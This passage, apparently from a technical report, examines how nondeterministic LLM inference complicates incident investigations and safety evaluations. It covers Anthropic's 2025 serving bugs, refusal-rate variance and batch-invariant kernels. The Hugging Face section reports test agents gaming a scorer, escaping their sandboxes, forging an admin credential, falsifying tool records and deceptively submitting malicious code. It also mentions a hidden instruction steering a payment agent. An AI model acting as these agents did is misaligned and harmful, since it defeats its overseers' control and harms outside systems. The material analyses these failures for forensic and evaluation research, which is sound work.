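How well an investigator can tell these explanations apart depends on their access to the system. Dehghantanha and Homayoun distinguish three levels. White-box access includes the model's weights and training data. Grey-box access covers the records of the system around the model, such as prompts, logs, retrieved documents and tool calls. Black-box access is limited to inputs, outputs and other behaviour visible from outside.

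They apply these levels to their invented case of the financial assistant that recommends a fraudulent product. The table adds the replay methods each party could use.

| Access | Investigator | Possible replays | Finding | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White-box | The model's provider | All four, if it kept the necessary records | Poisoned training examples caused the behaviour | High |
| Grey-box | The financial firm | Recorded-output replay, and live runs through the provider's service | A suspicious document doesn't reproduce the behaviour by itself | Medium |
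| Black-box | The regulator | Live runs of whichever version is now available | The system behaved harmfully, but the cause is unclear | Low |

The regulator has a further problem in this scenario because the provider has already updated the model. Dehghantanha and Homayoun therefore call for model version attestation, a verifiable link between an output and the version and configuration that produced it.

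Their confidence levels are a reasonable starting point, but the strength of a conclusion depends on more than access. If a provider has the weights but kept no record of batch sizes or cache contents, it can't reproduce the original calculation exactly either. The strength of the firm's finding about the document depends on how many times it ran the test. Methods for tracing behaviour to training examples are often approximate, as Dehghantanha and Homayoun acknowledge, so the provider's "high" confidence would need support from other evidence.

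Outside investigators can sometimes get more access. Ezell and colleagues suggest that, after a severe incident, developers could let investigators work on site or through a special interface, using the original model version and runtime environment. Investigators would then need to rely less on the provider's account of what a re-run showed.

Independent access matters because nondeterminism can provide plausible deniability, as Dehghantanha and Homayoun warn. A provider could dismiss a genuine complaint because it couldn't reproduce the output, or describe a recurring fault as a one-off. A dishonest customer could invent an output and blame every failed re-run on chance. Even after 300 re-runs that find nothing, all of these explanations may remain possible. Records held by someone else, such as a bank's record of a payment, can help decide between them. Forced replay can also help by showing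 that the recorded text is extremely improbable for the model that supposedly wrote it.

### Is exact replay necessary?

Exact replay arguably matters less than it seems. A company that wants to prevent another bad refund needs to know how often the agent makes that mistake and what makes it more likely. It can learn both by resampling, without the original batch or seed, but not by reproducing one payment bit for bit. A fix that works only under the exact conditions of one incident would also be of little use.

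That is convincing for prevention, but an investigation may also have to establish who was responsible for one particular payment. The rates from resampling can sometimes help with that. In the earlier example, the agent paid in 40% of runs with the hidden instruction and 2% without it. If the instruction never prevents a payment that would otherwise have happened, the share of payments in the first group that it caused is

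$$\frac{0.40-0.02}{0.40}=95\%$$

If the model makes the payment in 30% of runs with the instruction and 20% without it, the instruction accounts for 33% of the payments made when it is present. It makes payment more likely, but most of those payments would have happened without it, and the rates can't show whether this one would have.

Rates are even less useful when the dispute is about whether the model produced the output. Suppose a provider claims that a customer altered the log to show the model approving a payment, and the model approves payments like that one in 5% of runs. That rate shows only that the customer's account is possible. If an independent investigator restores the original model, input, seed and serving state and gets the same long output token for token, the provider's claim becomes very hard to defend.

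Exact replay can also distinguish a model's behaviour from a fault in the system running it. Faults in serving software can corrupt a model's answers, as happened at Anthropic in 2025, and so can defective chips. If software and hardware that work correctly reproduce the harmful output exactly, neither kind of fault is needed to explain it. If resampling often produces similar outputs, the same conclusion is likely, but for a rare output exact replay may be the only direct test.

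An investigator can use exact replay to establish that the recorded calculation led to that payment, but not to determine whether the agent would have made it without the hidden instruction. Reusing the seed after removing the instruction doesn't solve this, because the new text soon diverges from the original and the same random draws then apply to different choices. Shah identifies this as an unsolved difficulty in measuring the direct effect of a single step. The investigator therefore has to estimate the answer from repeated runs.

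## Two investigations: Anthropic's 2025 output faults and the 2026 attack on Hugging Face

In August 2025, users of Anthropic's Claude models complained that the answers had become worse. Engineers traced the complaints to three faults in the software that served the models. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data, and outside researchers tried to establish why. Re-running the model was of limited use in both investigations. Anthropic couldn't reliably reproduce the failures even though it had the models, and OpenAI had restricted access to the model responsible for most of the attack.

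### Three faults at once

Anthropic runs Claude on NVIDIA GPUs, Amazon Trainium chips and Google TPUs. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three faults that overlapped in late August and early September.

| Fault | Active | Models | Share of requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests sent to the wrong servers | 5 August to 4 September, with the last fixes on 18 September | Sonnet 4 | 0.8% at first, 16% in the worst hour |
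| Corrupted output | 25 August to 2 September | Opus 4.1, Opus 4, Sonnet 4 | No figure given |
| Wrong token selection | 25 or 26 August to 12 September | Haiku 3.5, probably some Sonnet 4 and Opus 3 | No figure given |

The routing fault sent some requests to servers Anthropic had set up for a forthcoming version of Sonnet 4 that could handle a million tokens of text. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic spread requests across its servers made the fault much more common, and the fault peaked two days later. About 30% of people who used Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code, during this period had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server.

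Follow-up messages tended to go to the same server as the first, so some users got one poor answer after another while others noticed nothing. The share of misrouted Sonnet 4 requests also varied by platform, peaking at 0.18% on Amazon's cloud service and staying below 0.0004% on Google's.

A wrong setting on the TPU servers caused the corrupted output. The servers occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context, so some people who asked a question in English got Thai or Chinese characters in the answer, and others got code with obvious syntax errors.

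### The token-selection fault

The third fault also occurred on TPUs, which are not GPUs, but it involved the same number formats and dependence on compiled code.

Before Claude samples a token, the software discards the unlikely ones using a method called top-p sampling. It ranks the tokens by probability and keeps the most likely ones until their probabilities add up to at least a threshold, usually 0.99 or 0.999. In the earlier refund example, with a threshold of 0.95, the software would keep only the lookup, escalation and clarification, whose probabilities add up to 0.981, so Claude could never deny the refund.

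Ranking tokens by probability is slow on a large model because the probabilities are spread over dozens of chips. Anthropic therefore used approximate top-k, which quickly finds the $k$ most probable tokens but may make mistakes among the least likely ones. These mistakes are normally harmless.

In December 2024, Anthropic's engineers noticed that the TPU software sometimes dropped the most probable token at temperature zero. They added a workaround and later found the cause. The model calculated probabilities in BF16, but Google's XLA compiler converted some operations to FP32 because TPUs run them faster in FP32. Two operations that should have agreed on the most probable token could then disagree.

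For example, suppose one operation computes the highest token probability as 0.4004 in FP32, and the next keeps only tokens whose probability is at least that high. BF16 can't represent 0.4004 exactly, so if the second operation uses BF16, it rounds the most probable token's probability to 0.400390625. This is below the threshold of 0.4004, so the software drops the token.

In late August 2025, the engineers deployed new sampling code that fixed this mismatch, and they removed the workaround. But the workaround had been hiding a more serious bug in approximate top-k, which returned completely wrong results for certain batch sizes and model configurations.

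This is much worse than an ordinary rounding difference, which usually swaps two tokens that were almost tied, because the bug could remove a token that was clearly the most likely. In the refund example, the lookup has a probability of 64%. If the software dropped it and kept the next two options, the agent would escalate the case 59% of the time and ask for clarification the other 41%. Numerical precision contributed to the fault indirectly, by leading the engineers to rewrite the code, which exposed an incorrect operation.

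The symptoms changed depending on which operations ran just before or after, and on whether debugging tools were switched on. This was probably because compilers often merge neighbouring operations, so adding a debugging tool can change the code that the engineer is trying to inspect. The same prompt could work in one request and fail in the next. When the engineers ran their test program for the bug on an ordinary processor, it gave the right answer.

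Anthropic confirmed the bug in Haiku 3.5 and withdrew the new code from that model on 4 September. Users' reports about Opus 3 fitted the same pattern, so Anthropic withdrew the code there too on 12 September. Its engineers could not reproduce the bug in Sonnet 4, despite an extensive investigation, but withdrew the code anyway. That was sensible, because a bug that depends on the batch size and on neighbouring code can easily occur in normal service without appearing in a test.

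The permanent fix was to use an exact top-k operation, which had become fast enough to be practical, and to run more of the calculation in FP32. Anthropic accepted a small loss of efficiency.

Repeatable inference would have made this fault much easier to find, because a prompt that failed once would have failed again. It would not by itself have prevented the fault, since a program can return the same wrong answer every time. The log of batch sizes that Cankaya proposes might also have helped investigators find it, by showing which sizes the failures had in common.

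### Why the diagnosis took weeks

The routing fault, the first to appear, began on 5 August, but Anthropic started investigating only in late August, when complaints became more frequent and persistent. On 9 September, it reported two resolved faults on its status page, *Model output quality* (2025). On 12 September, it announced that it had found the causes of all the reported problems.

The faults overlapped, which was one reason for the delay. Each fault produced different symptoms at different rates on different platforms, so the complaints contradicted one another and looked like random variation.

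Anthropic's evaluations also failed to detect the decline. Before releasing a change, the company normally runs benchmarks and safety tests, has engineers try the model, and deploys the change to a small group. Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, which can leave its final answer and its test score unchanged. Anthropic also concluded that it had relied too much on noisy evaluations. Even if every misrouted request had produced a wrong answer, a fault that affected 0.8% of requests would have lowered a score by less than one percentage point. A test that didn't go through the normal routing system would not have detected that fault.

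Privacy rules slowed the engineers further. Anthropic restricts when its staff can read users' conversations, especially ones that the user hasn't reported. This protects users, but the engineers often lacked the failing prompts they needed for a re-run. They also had no clear way to connect complaints with recent changes. When complaints rose sharply on 29 August, nobody immediately linked them to that day's change in how the company distributed requests.

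Anthropic responded by developing evaluations that better distinguish working systems from broken ones and running them continuously on the servers that customers use. It added a test for unexpected characters and promised better tools for investigating user reports while preserving privacy.

A later case suggests that numerical behaviour was not the main reason for the slow diagnosis. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, from April 2026, describes three more changes that made answers worse. Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning, added an instruction to keep answers short, and introduced a bug that repeatedly deleted the model's earlier reasoning. All three changes were in the software around the model, and the servers running the model worked correctly.

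Even so, neither staff use nor evaluations reproduced the problems at first. Each change affected different users on a different schedule, so together they again looked like a general, inconsistent decline. Two unrelated experiments hid the deletion bug from the engineers, who took more than a week to find it.

### The attack on Hugging Face

The 2026 attack began with ExploitGym, a test of whether AI agents can exploit software vulnerabilities. OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents on it in early July and intended to keep them isolated from one another. The task was impossible for an estimated 30% to 40% of the target programs. Agents looking for a way to cheat discovered that they shared a store of software packages, called Artifactory, and turned part of it into a message board.

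METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, investigated the attack with Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Three researchers spent a total of six days at OpenAI over three visits. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents used the message board and about 700 of them took part in the attack.

METR concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked. The agents had already found a way to generate the answers, but believed the scorer would read their transcripts and reject answers obtained that way. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check. The researchers could establish all this from the agents' messages and recorded reasoning, without running a model again. Early coverage, including The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause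 investigations*, had described the aim as stealing solutions to the test.

### How complete was the record?

OpenAI gave the researchers 1.2 million entries from the message board. Most were fragments of files, and the researchers reassembled them into about 6,000 files and 63,000 separate messages. They also received about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents, including the agents' reasoning. Many of these transcripts were millions of tokens long.

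The collection was much smaller at the end of the first visit, when the researchers had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. To find out how much was missing, the researchers drew messages at random from the board and looked for the agents that had written them. They could trace only three of the 15 messages about Hugging Face. OpenAI repeated the check on a larger sample and estimated that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the relevant activity.

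For the third visit, OpenAI ran a simpler and broader search for agents that had used the board. The researchers then repeated their check with 100 random messages. They traced 93 of them to the exact actions that produced them and identified a likely author for another six. METR estimates that the final collection covered a little over 90% of the activity on the board.

The investigators could make this check because they had two separate records of the same events. From the transcripts alone, they could not have told directly that the first set covered less than a third of the activity.

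### Missing times, lost activity and false entries

The transcripts gave approximate start and end times for each agent but no times for individual actions. The researchers estimated the action times from moments when an agent saw the actual time, for example in a reply from a website. If an agent saw 10:00 and then, ten steps later, 10:10, the method put the fifth step at 10:05, even if the first step had taken nine minutes.

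They tested the method by hiding about 139,000 known times and estimating them from their neighbours. The median error was 12 seconds, and 99.8% of estimates were within five minutes, but the worst was about nine hours off. The test also overrepresents stretches of a transcript with many known times, so estimates elsewhere may be less accurate, particularly near the start or end of a run. The estimates are accurate enough for an hour-by-hour account of the attack, but they can leave doubt about which of two agents discovered something first.

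Some activity was missing altogether. The agents worked in containers (isolated software environments) that occasionally reset to an earlier state. A reset erased the recent part of an agent's transcript and memory, but its messages stayed on the board. One agent reasoned about finding messages from itself that it didn't remember sending. METR estimates that resets removed 3% to 4% of what the agents did after they found the board. Other transcripts stopped hours before the agent's last message.

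About 7% of the transcripts contained falsified records of tool calls. The cases METR found were small tests and easy to spot, but it couldn't rule out subtler ones. Where a record was falsified, the transcript doesn't reliably show what the agent did, and replaying the recorded outputs would only repeat the false results. The victim's records are more useful here. In its own analysis, Hugging Face counted about 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days, according to The Decoder.

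The researchers could read only a small part of this material themselves. They gave most of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, using about $400,000 of computing that OpenAI provided free. The agents produced well over a thousand pages and made serious mistakes. One missed a large amount of data when preparing a chart, and another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts.

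The AI analysts also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they studied. One agent had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to Hugging Face under a harmless description, but the analyst's summary didn't make clear that this was deceptive. When the researchers asked a second analyst to review the case, it suggested that the first may have overstated the problem, because other agents had approved the action.

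About 5% of the agents in the attack ran on GPT-5.6 Sol too, so the investigators were relying on a model they were also investigating. METR didn't notice the model lying but couldn't rule that out. METR also says that analysing so much data in the available time would have been impossible without AI.

### Containing a model and keeping it available

The other 95% or so of the agents ran on an unreleased research model. After the incident, OpenAI "deactivated, encrypted, and restricted it from research access". The METR and Redwood researchers couldn't query it, and OpenAI told them that its own researchers couldn't either. This ruled out fresh re-runs, forced replay and resampling for the model that did most of the damage.

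Before the investigation began, METR had described the access that outside investigators need. The table compares those requests, as The Decoder reports them, with the access the researchers had at OpenAI.

| Access METR asks for | Access at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| Permission to run every model involved and try to reproduce the behaviour in similar situations | GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the main model |
| Complete transcripts or environments | About 1,300 transcripts, most with small gaps, and no direct access to OpenAI's infrastructure |
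| Interviews with staff | Conversations with nine researchers |
| AI searches of the training data for similar incidents | Outside the agreed scope |
| For deeper investigations, experiments that remove parts of the training data | Outside the agreed scope |

The agreed scope also excluded the question of whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. Answering it would require resampling under changed conditions, as in the shutdown experiments.

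OpenAI had good reasons to be cautious about reproducing the attack, because giving the main model live tools again could have caused a second one. These agents had broken out of the environments meant to contain them, and some had gained administrator access to parts of OpenAI's own systems. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), another internal model found key material left over from earlier agent activity and used it to create a new administrator credential.

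Critics were not convinced that this justified a complete lock. In comments on the LessWrong version of the report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, one reader saw no good reason to bar OpenAI's own researchers permanently. Another suspected that the company wanted to protect research secrets. Commenters also objected that OpenAI had set the scope and could redact the report. METR acknowledges that its wish to encourage future cooperation influenced some editorial decisions, but it stands by its conclusions and describes OpenAI as forthcoming.

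Two options fall between normal research access and none. Forced replay carries comparatively little risk, because the model generates no new text and needs no tools. It could help investigators check whether parts of a transcript came from that model. Resampling is riskier but more informative. Investigators could run the model on an isolated computer, with simulated tool results, and record only its next decision. Both options depend on OpenAI having kept the weights and the software needed to run them, so encrypting the model would not rule them out, but deleting it would.

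Containment can also destroy other evidence. In June, agents were already leaving messages for one another in Artifactory. Their heavy use caused an outage on 4 July, and two days later OpenAI replaced it with a fresh copy, which erased the messages. By 8 July, new agents had started another message board. METR saw only one transcript from before the replacement and had to rely on OpenAI's assurance that it was missing no critical steps from the days in between. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* dates the first unexpected communication between agents to May, before the period that METR was allowed to investigate. An offline copy of the old store would have preserved the messages while keeping them out of the agents' reach.

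### Was nondeterminism the obstacle?

Nondeterminism made Anthropic's 2025 faults harder to investigate. The engineers had the models, the code and the hardware, but the same prompt could succeed or fail depending on conditions unrelated to it. Missing examples and insensitive tests also held them back, and both difficulties recurred in the investigation of the 2026 attack on Hugging Face, which involved no numerical fault.

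METR's discussion of its limitations covers missing records, restricted access and unreliable analysts, but not nondeterminism. The attack could still have been hard to repeat, because hundreds of agents were reacting to one another and to live websites, and one changed message could have altered what many of them did next. The main model was unavailable, so nobody got far enough to face this difficulty.

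Exact replay would also have added little to some of the main findings, because the record already contained hundreds of runs. Of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90% soon joined in. An investigator can conclude that joining was normal behaviour for these agents in that situation without reproducing any of those runs.

The 533 runs were not independent, however, because the agents were encouraging one another. One wrote in its reasoning that the attack was outside the intended scope, but that the task was impossible and its peers were taking part. To find out how much the peers mattered, someone would have to run the model again without their messages.

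## Run-to-run variation in safety evaluations

Noisy scores were one reason Anthropic's tests missed the 2025 faults, and safety evaluation scores are noisy too. Some safety evaluations measure how often a model refuses dangerous requests, and others measure whether an agent can carry out a dangerous task, such as breaking into a computer. A company may use the results to decide whether to release a model or add safeguards to it.

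Whether an evaluation counts as repeatable depends on whether the verdict on each test item, the overall score, or the pass-or-fail decision has to stay the same. Suppose a model answers 1,000 harmful prompts twice and 40 verdicts (4%) change, 22 from refusal to compliance and 18 the other way. The refusal rate falls by only 0.4 percentage points, so the decision changes only if the score was already within 0.4 points of the pass mark. In Rane's and Ronan's tests on ordinary benchmarks, a few percent of individual results also changed, and in Rane's the total hardly moved.

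### Refusals across seeds

In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2026) gave 876 harmful prompts to four models with 7 to 12 billion weights. Each model answered every prompt with five seeds at each of four temperatures. A judge model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, labelled each answer as a refusal, a partial answer or full compliance. The table shows how often the five answers to a prompt did not all get the same label.

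| Temperature | Gemma 3 12B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Qwen 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.9% | 5.1% | 9.2% | 12.0% |
| 0.3 | 9.9% | 12.7% | 15.4% | 17.6% |
| 0.7 | 11.3% | 17.2% | 20.1% | 18.6% |
| 1 | 12.6% | 23.6% | 22.8% | 18.4% |

The seed has no effect under greedy decoding, so it can't explain the flips at temperature zero. Numerical differences are a likely cause, since Larsen ran the models in batches with vLLM's default settings. Llama gave five byte-identical answers to 73.4% of the prompts, but Qwen 2.5 did so for only 17.6%.

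Flips were most common on requests whose harmfulness is debatable. In an exploratory breakdown by topic, 89% of the 112 prompts about copyrighted material had unstable labels, compared with none of the 15 about self-harm. Some flips were only between a refusal and a partial answer. Across all temperatures and models, 24.9% of prompts flipped at least once. This figure falls to 17.8% if partial answers count as compliance and 11.4% if they count as refusals.

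A single greedy run still predicted Llama's usual behavior at that setting well. Its label matched the majority label of the five greedy answers 98.7% of the time. At temperature 1, a single answer matched the majority 90.3% of the time, and the majority of three answers matched it 94.8%. These figures slightly overstate agreement because the answers being checked are among the five used to determine the majority.

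### Noise from the judging model

Some of these flips came from the judge. Larsen looked at prompts where a model had given the same answer five times, so the judge must have caused any difference in the labels. The labels differed on 9 of 154 such prompts for Qwen 2.5 and 1 of 643 for Llama.

At least 9 of Qwen 2.5's 81 flips at temperature zero therefore came from the judge. The real number may be much higher. If the judge was equally inconsistent on all 876 prompts, it would have produced about 51 flips by itself. The judge ran at its default temperature of 1, so deliberate sampling probably caused some of its inconsistency.

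Setting the judge's temperature to zero reduces flips but doesn't eliminate them. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) reports that this cut the flip rate from 13.3% to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini, but only from 13.9% to 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini.

*Pinned and Still Unstable* (Ayyagari, 2026) measured the variation that comes from the judge alone by generating every answer once and having four judges grade the same answers ten times at temperature zero. The chance that two runs of a judge disagreed about an item ranged from 0.13% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to almost 10% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The tests compared the general quality of answers, not their safety, and the study did not try to establish the cause of the disagreements.

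For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the main judge in the study, two runs disagreed on 4.9% of the items in one test. The disagreements were concentrated in close calls. About 12% of items received more than one verdict over the ten runs, and any two runs disagreed on about 40% of those. Larsen's table gives the share of prompts that flipped at least once, so its percentages can't be compared directly with the 4.9% rate for pairs of runs. Larsen's measure also rises with the number of seeds, even if the model is no less stable.

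Most of this noise disappeared from the totals. With Gemini as judge, the same models made up the top three and top five in all ten runs. With the two Claude Sonnet judges, the top three or top five changed in about half of all pairs of runs. Switching judges could matter more than re-running one. On one test, Gemini and the Sonnet judges put 18% to 29% of model pairs in opposite orders. Ayyagari recommends running each judge at least five times and using more than one judge, since repetition averages out random noise but not a consistent bias.

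### Flips that cancel out

Safety testers often disguise harmful requests, for example by replacing Latin letters with Cyrillic ones that look the same, and count how many the model refuses. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) used 100 harmful requests and 100 harmless ones on matching topics to measure the harm gap, which is the refusal rate for harmful requests minus the rate for harmless ones.

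When Zhang and colleagues repeated their tests with greedy decoding, only 12% to 58% of the responses were byte-identical, and 1.0% to 4.3% of the verdicts flipped. The harm gap moved by only one to six points over four to eight repeats for each model. They attribute the changes in the text to batching. The judge may have caused some of the flipped verdicts, because its results also shifted by up to four points when it regraded unchanged responses.

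If $m$ verdicts flip and each is equally likely to go either way, the flips partly cancel and the net change is typically about $\sqrt{m}$. With four flips among the harmful requests and four among the harmless ones, the harm gap would typically move by $\sqrt{8}$, or about three points. In a test ten times as large with the same flip rate, it would typically move by about 0.9 points.

The flips won't cancel out if most go in the same direction, as they might if a software fault made a model less likely to refuse. Zhang and colleagues warn that the near-cancellation in their tests may not hold under other conditions.

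A stable score can also be useless. Llama 3.1 8B refused 92% of harmful requests and 10% of harmless ones when they were in plain text, but 99% of both when they were disguised. A test that sent only the disguised harmful requests would have given a high, repeatable score to a model that could no longer tell them from harmless ones.

### Scores in agent evaluations

The two Django runs that diverged at the 94th token came from a study of 60,000 agent trajectories by Bjarnason and colleagues. They tested three models with two kinds of agent software at two temperature settings, and ran all 500 programming tasks ten times in each of the 12 configurations. The best and worst of the ten scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points, depending on the configuration.

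Setting the temperature to zero did not make the scores more stable. The standard deviation between runs ranged from 1.0 to 1.8 points at that setting and exceeded 1.5 in three of the six configurations. With one combination of model and software, it rose from 0.7 at the recommended temperature to 1.2 at temperature zero.

Results on individual tasks varied much more than the totals. The model DeepSWE-preview solved 34.4% of tasks on an average run with one kind of agent software. It solved 52.9% at least once in five attempts, but only 15.5% all five times. If the tasks were cyberattacks, 52.9% might be the most relevant figure, because an attacker can retry and needs to succeed only once.

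Agents' results also vary for reasons other than GPU arithmetic. Yang, Yang and Liu (2026), in *WatchPoint*, ran the same model twice at temperature zero on a test of building websites. Between the two runs, 113 of 980 tasks (11.5%) changed between pass and fail. With a second model, 104 of 820 (12.7%) did. Their logs showed web servers that started slowly, commands that timed out and files listed in a different order. The test also skips the rest of a project once an agent has failed a task twice, so one early difference can change many later results.

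### A score near a safety threshold

In one of Bjarnason and colleagues' configurations at temperature zero, Qwen3-32B's ten scores averaged 22.3%, with a standard deviation of 1.8 points and a range of 19.8% to 25.2%. If an agent's scores on a test of dangerous tasks varied in the same way, and a company required extra safeguards for any agent that scored 24% or more, the agent could fall on either side of the threshold depending on the run.

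The average is below the threshold, but the highest score is above it, so a company that happened to get that run would have to add the safeguards. If the scores follow a normal distribution, a single run has about a 17% chance of reaching 24%. Two evaluators who each ran the test once would reach opposite decisions about 29% of the time.

Averaging several runs makes the decision much more reliable, because the standard deviation of an average of $n$ independent runs is the single-run standard deviation divided by $\sqrt{n}$.

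| Runs averaged | Standard deviation of the average (points) | Chance of reaching 24% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.8 | 17% |
| 3 | 1.0 | 5% |
| 5 | 0.8 | 1.7% |
| 10 | 0.6 | 0.1% |

Now suppose the agent's true average is 25%, so it does need the safeguards. A single run has a 29% chance of scoring below 24% and wrongly clearing the agent. If the company runs the test five times and reports only the lowest score, that chance rises to 82%. The chance is the same if the company reruns the test until the agent passes, up to a total of five runs. The company should therefore decide how many runs to do, and how to combine their scores, before it sees any results.

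### Intervals, pairs and the number of runs

For ten runs averaging 22.3% with a standard deviation of 1.8 points, the 95% confidence interval is about 21.0% to 23.6%, entirely below the threshold. This interval only accounts for variation between runs of the same 500 tasks. If those tasks are meant to represent dangerous tasks in general, a different selection could have given a different score. That adds uncertainty of up to about 3.6 points in either direction, which can only be reduced by using more tasks.

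This second kind of uncertainty can easily be larger. In Ayyagari's study, adjacent models in the rankings couldn't be separated reliably, mainly because of the limited selection of prompts rather than the judge's noise.

For the same reason, an evaluator learns less from ten answers to one prompt than from one answer to each of ten unrelated prompts. *MARO* (2026), a study of question answering, follows 2024 advice from the statistician Evan Miller to use clustered standard errors. These treat related results, such as repeated answers to one question, as a group instead of as independent evidence.

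Miller also recommended comparing two models question by question. This removes the variation that comes from some questions being harder than others. In one of Zhang and colleagues' comparisons, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B received different verdicts on seven of 100 disguised harmful prompts, and Llama was the one that refused in all seven cases. If each difference were equally likely to go either way, the chance of all seven going the same way would be

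$$2 \times \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^7 = 1.6\%$$

That is good evidence of a real difference on those prompts. In another comparison, between two training stages of one model, five verdicts changed, all in the same direction. If the stages did not really differ, the chance of that would be 6.3%, just above the usual 5% limit. This method, McNemar's test, ignores prompts on which the verdicts agree. Random flips between runs add differences in both directions, which makes a real difference harder to detect.

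With whole-run scores, the number of runs needed depends on the size of the difference. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of $\delta$ points at the 5% level, when scores have a standard deviation of $\sigma$ points, an evaluator needs about

$$n \approx \frac{15.7\,\sigma^2}{\delta^2}$$

runs of each agent. For a typical standard deviation of 1.5 points, Bjarnason and colleagues give nine runs of each agent to detect a two-point difference and 36 to detect a one-point difference. Halving the difference quadruples the number of runs.

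### Why rare behaviour needs many samples

A safety test can give the same reassuring score every time and still miss a rare dangerous behaviour. Suppose a test has 1,000 prompts. The model has a 5% chance of giving a harmful answer to each of ten of them, and never gives one to the rest. If the model answers each prompt once, there is a 60% chance that none of its answers will be harmful. If it gives 20 independent answers to each prompt, it will produce ten harmful answers on average, and almost always at least one.

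Finding the behaviour takes fewer samples than measuring how often it occurs. The earlier 3/n rule gives an upper bound on the rate when a test finds no cases, but estimating the rate requires a reasonable number of them. To measure a rate of one in 1,000 to within about 20% either way, an evaluator needs around 100 cases, which takes about 100,000 samples.

A low rate of harmful answers can still matter if users can retry. If 1% of answers are harmful, a user who makes 16 independent attempts has a 15% chance of getting at least one.

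### Does deterministic testing hide dangerous behaviour?

*Stochastic CHAOS* (Joshi, Aggarwal et al., 2026) uses this effect of repeated attempts to argue against deterministic evaluation. Greedy decoding produces only one answer to each prompt. If that answer is safe, the test records no risk, even if the model would give a harmful answer 1% of the time when sampling. The paper concludes that such tests create an "illusion of robustness" and criticises Thinking Machines' effort to make inference deterministic.

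The argument holds when a company tests a model with greedy decoding but lets users sample from it. Joshi and colleagues report that attacks on Llama 3.1 8B succeed on 6% of prompts under greedy decoding and on 32% when the attacker gets eight samples. But the caption describes these results as simulations, so they illustrate the argument rather than test it. They also compare one attempt with eight, so part of the increase comes from the extra attempts.

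Greedy decoding (temperature zero) can give a misleading result, but it does not always make a model look safer. When DeepSWE-preview ran on the simpler agent software, it solved 20.4% of tasks at temperature zero and 31.4% at temperature 1. If those had been dangerous tasks, the greedy test would have understated the agent's ability by 11 percentage points. In Larsen's refusal tests, the models complied least often at temperature 1, at a rate of 3.0%. Larsen suggests that answers at that temperature may have been less coherent.

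This objection applies to greedy decoding, not to repeatable computation. A server with deterministic arithmetic can still sample at temperature 1. An evaluator can generate 1,000 answers to a prompt, using and recording a different seed for each. The answers still vary according to the model's probabilities, and harmful ones appear at their usual rate, but the evaluator can reproduce any answer exactly.

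Each prompt should have its own set of seeds. If all the prompts used the same seeds, they would get the same random draws, and an unusual draw could affect the whole test.

Leaving the arithmetic nondeterministic is also a poor substitute for sampling. Under greedy decoding, rounding differences mostly switch the output between tokens that were almost tied. If a harmful answer starts with a token the model gives a 1% probability, sampling would produce that token about once in 100 attempts, but rounding differences would very rarely produce it, even if the test were repeated many times.

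Joshi and colleagues recommend using fixed random seeds and a fixed number of samples for evaluations, and they accept that forensic analysis and scientific audits require exact replay.

Evaluators who rely entirely on a deterministic test setup can miss faults in the serving system. Anthropic's token-selection bug appeared only with certain batch sizes and model configurations, so a test that always used the same batch size could have missed it every time. An evaluator can look for such faults by running some of the tests on the servers that customers use, under normal traffic, and recording the batch sizes. If a harmful answer appears there but not in a deterministic run with the same seed, the serving system is one possible cause.

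## Methods that make inference repeatable, and their cost

vLLM and SGLang now have optional repeatable modes based on Thinking Machines' batch-invariant kernels, which stop other requests in the batch from changing a result. These modes slow the server down, sometimes severely, so several groups have looked for faster methods. Each method keeps a different condition constant, and an investigator has to restore that condition to repeat an output.

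### Batch-invariant kernels

Many operations in a language model work on each number separately, so the batch can't affect them. Thinking Machines had to change only the operations that add up many numbers: normalisation, matrix multiplication and attention.

Normalisation keeps the numbers in a token's list at a similar scale from layer to layer. A common version, RMSNorm, computes

$$y_i = \frac{g_i\,x_i}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} x_j^2 + \epsilon}}$$

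where the $x_i$ are the $n$ numbers in the list, the $g_i$ are learned weights and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. A kernel normally gives the whole sum for one token to one of the GPU's processors, so the order of addition doesn't depend on the other tokens. With a small batch, though, most of the processors would be idle, and fast kernels then split each sum among several of them. The batch-invariant kernel never splits the sum. It is slower for small batches, but those finish quickly anyway.

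The batch-invariant kernel for matrix multiplication uses the same tile size and instruction for every batch size and doesn't split sums. Each multiplication in a large model usually produces thousands of outputs per token, which is often enough work to keep the GPU busy without splitting sums.

Attention is harder to make repeatable, because the server may process the same token alone during decode or alongside many others during prefill. Thinking Machines changed the server to write new tokens into the key-value cache before the attention kernel starts, so the kernel reads old and new tokens as one list. In the earlier example of a 128-token text, the kernel always adds four subtotals, even if the server had already processed 80 of the tokens.

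The second change concerns how the kernel splits that list. It can't avoid splitting altogether without losing a lot of speed, since each request contributes only one new token at a time during decode. An obvious solution is to use the same number of parts every time, but this doesn't work. Suppose the server generates token 1,000 of a conversation by itself, and later recomputes it as part of a 1,024-token prompt. Chugh, in *Batch-Invariant Kernels*, compares two ways of splitting these lengths:

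| Rule | 1,000 tokens | 1,024 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Always four parts | 250, 250, 250, 250 | 256, 256, 256, 256 |
| Always parts of 256 | 256, 256, 256, 232 | 256, 256, 256, 256 |

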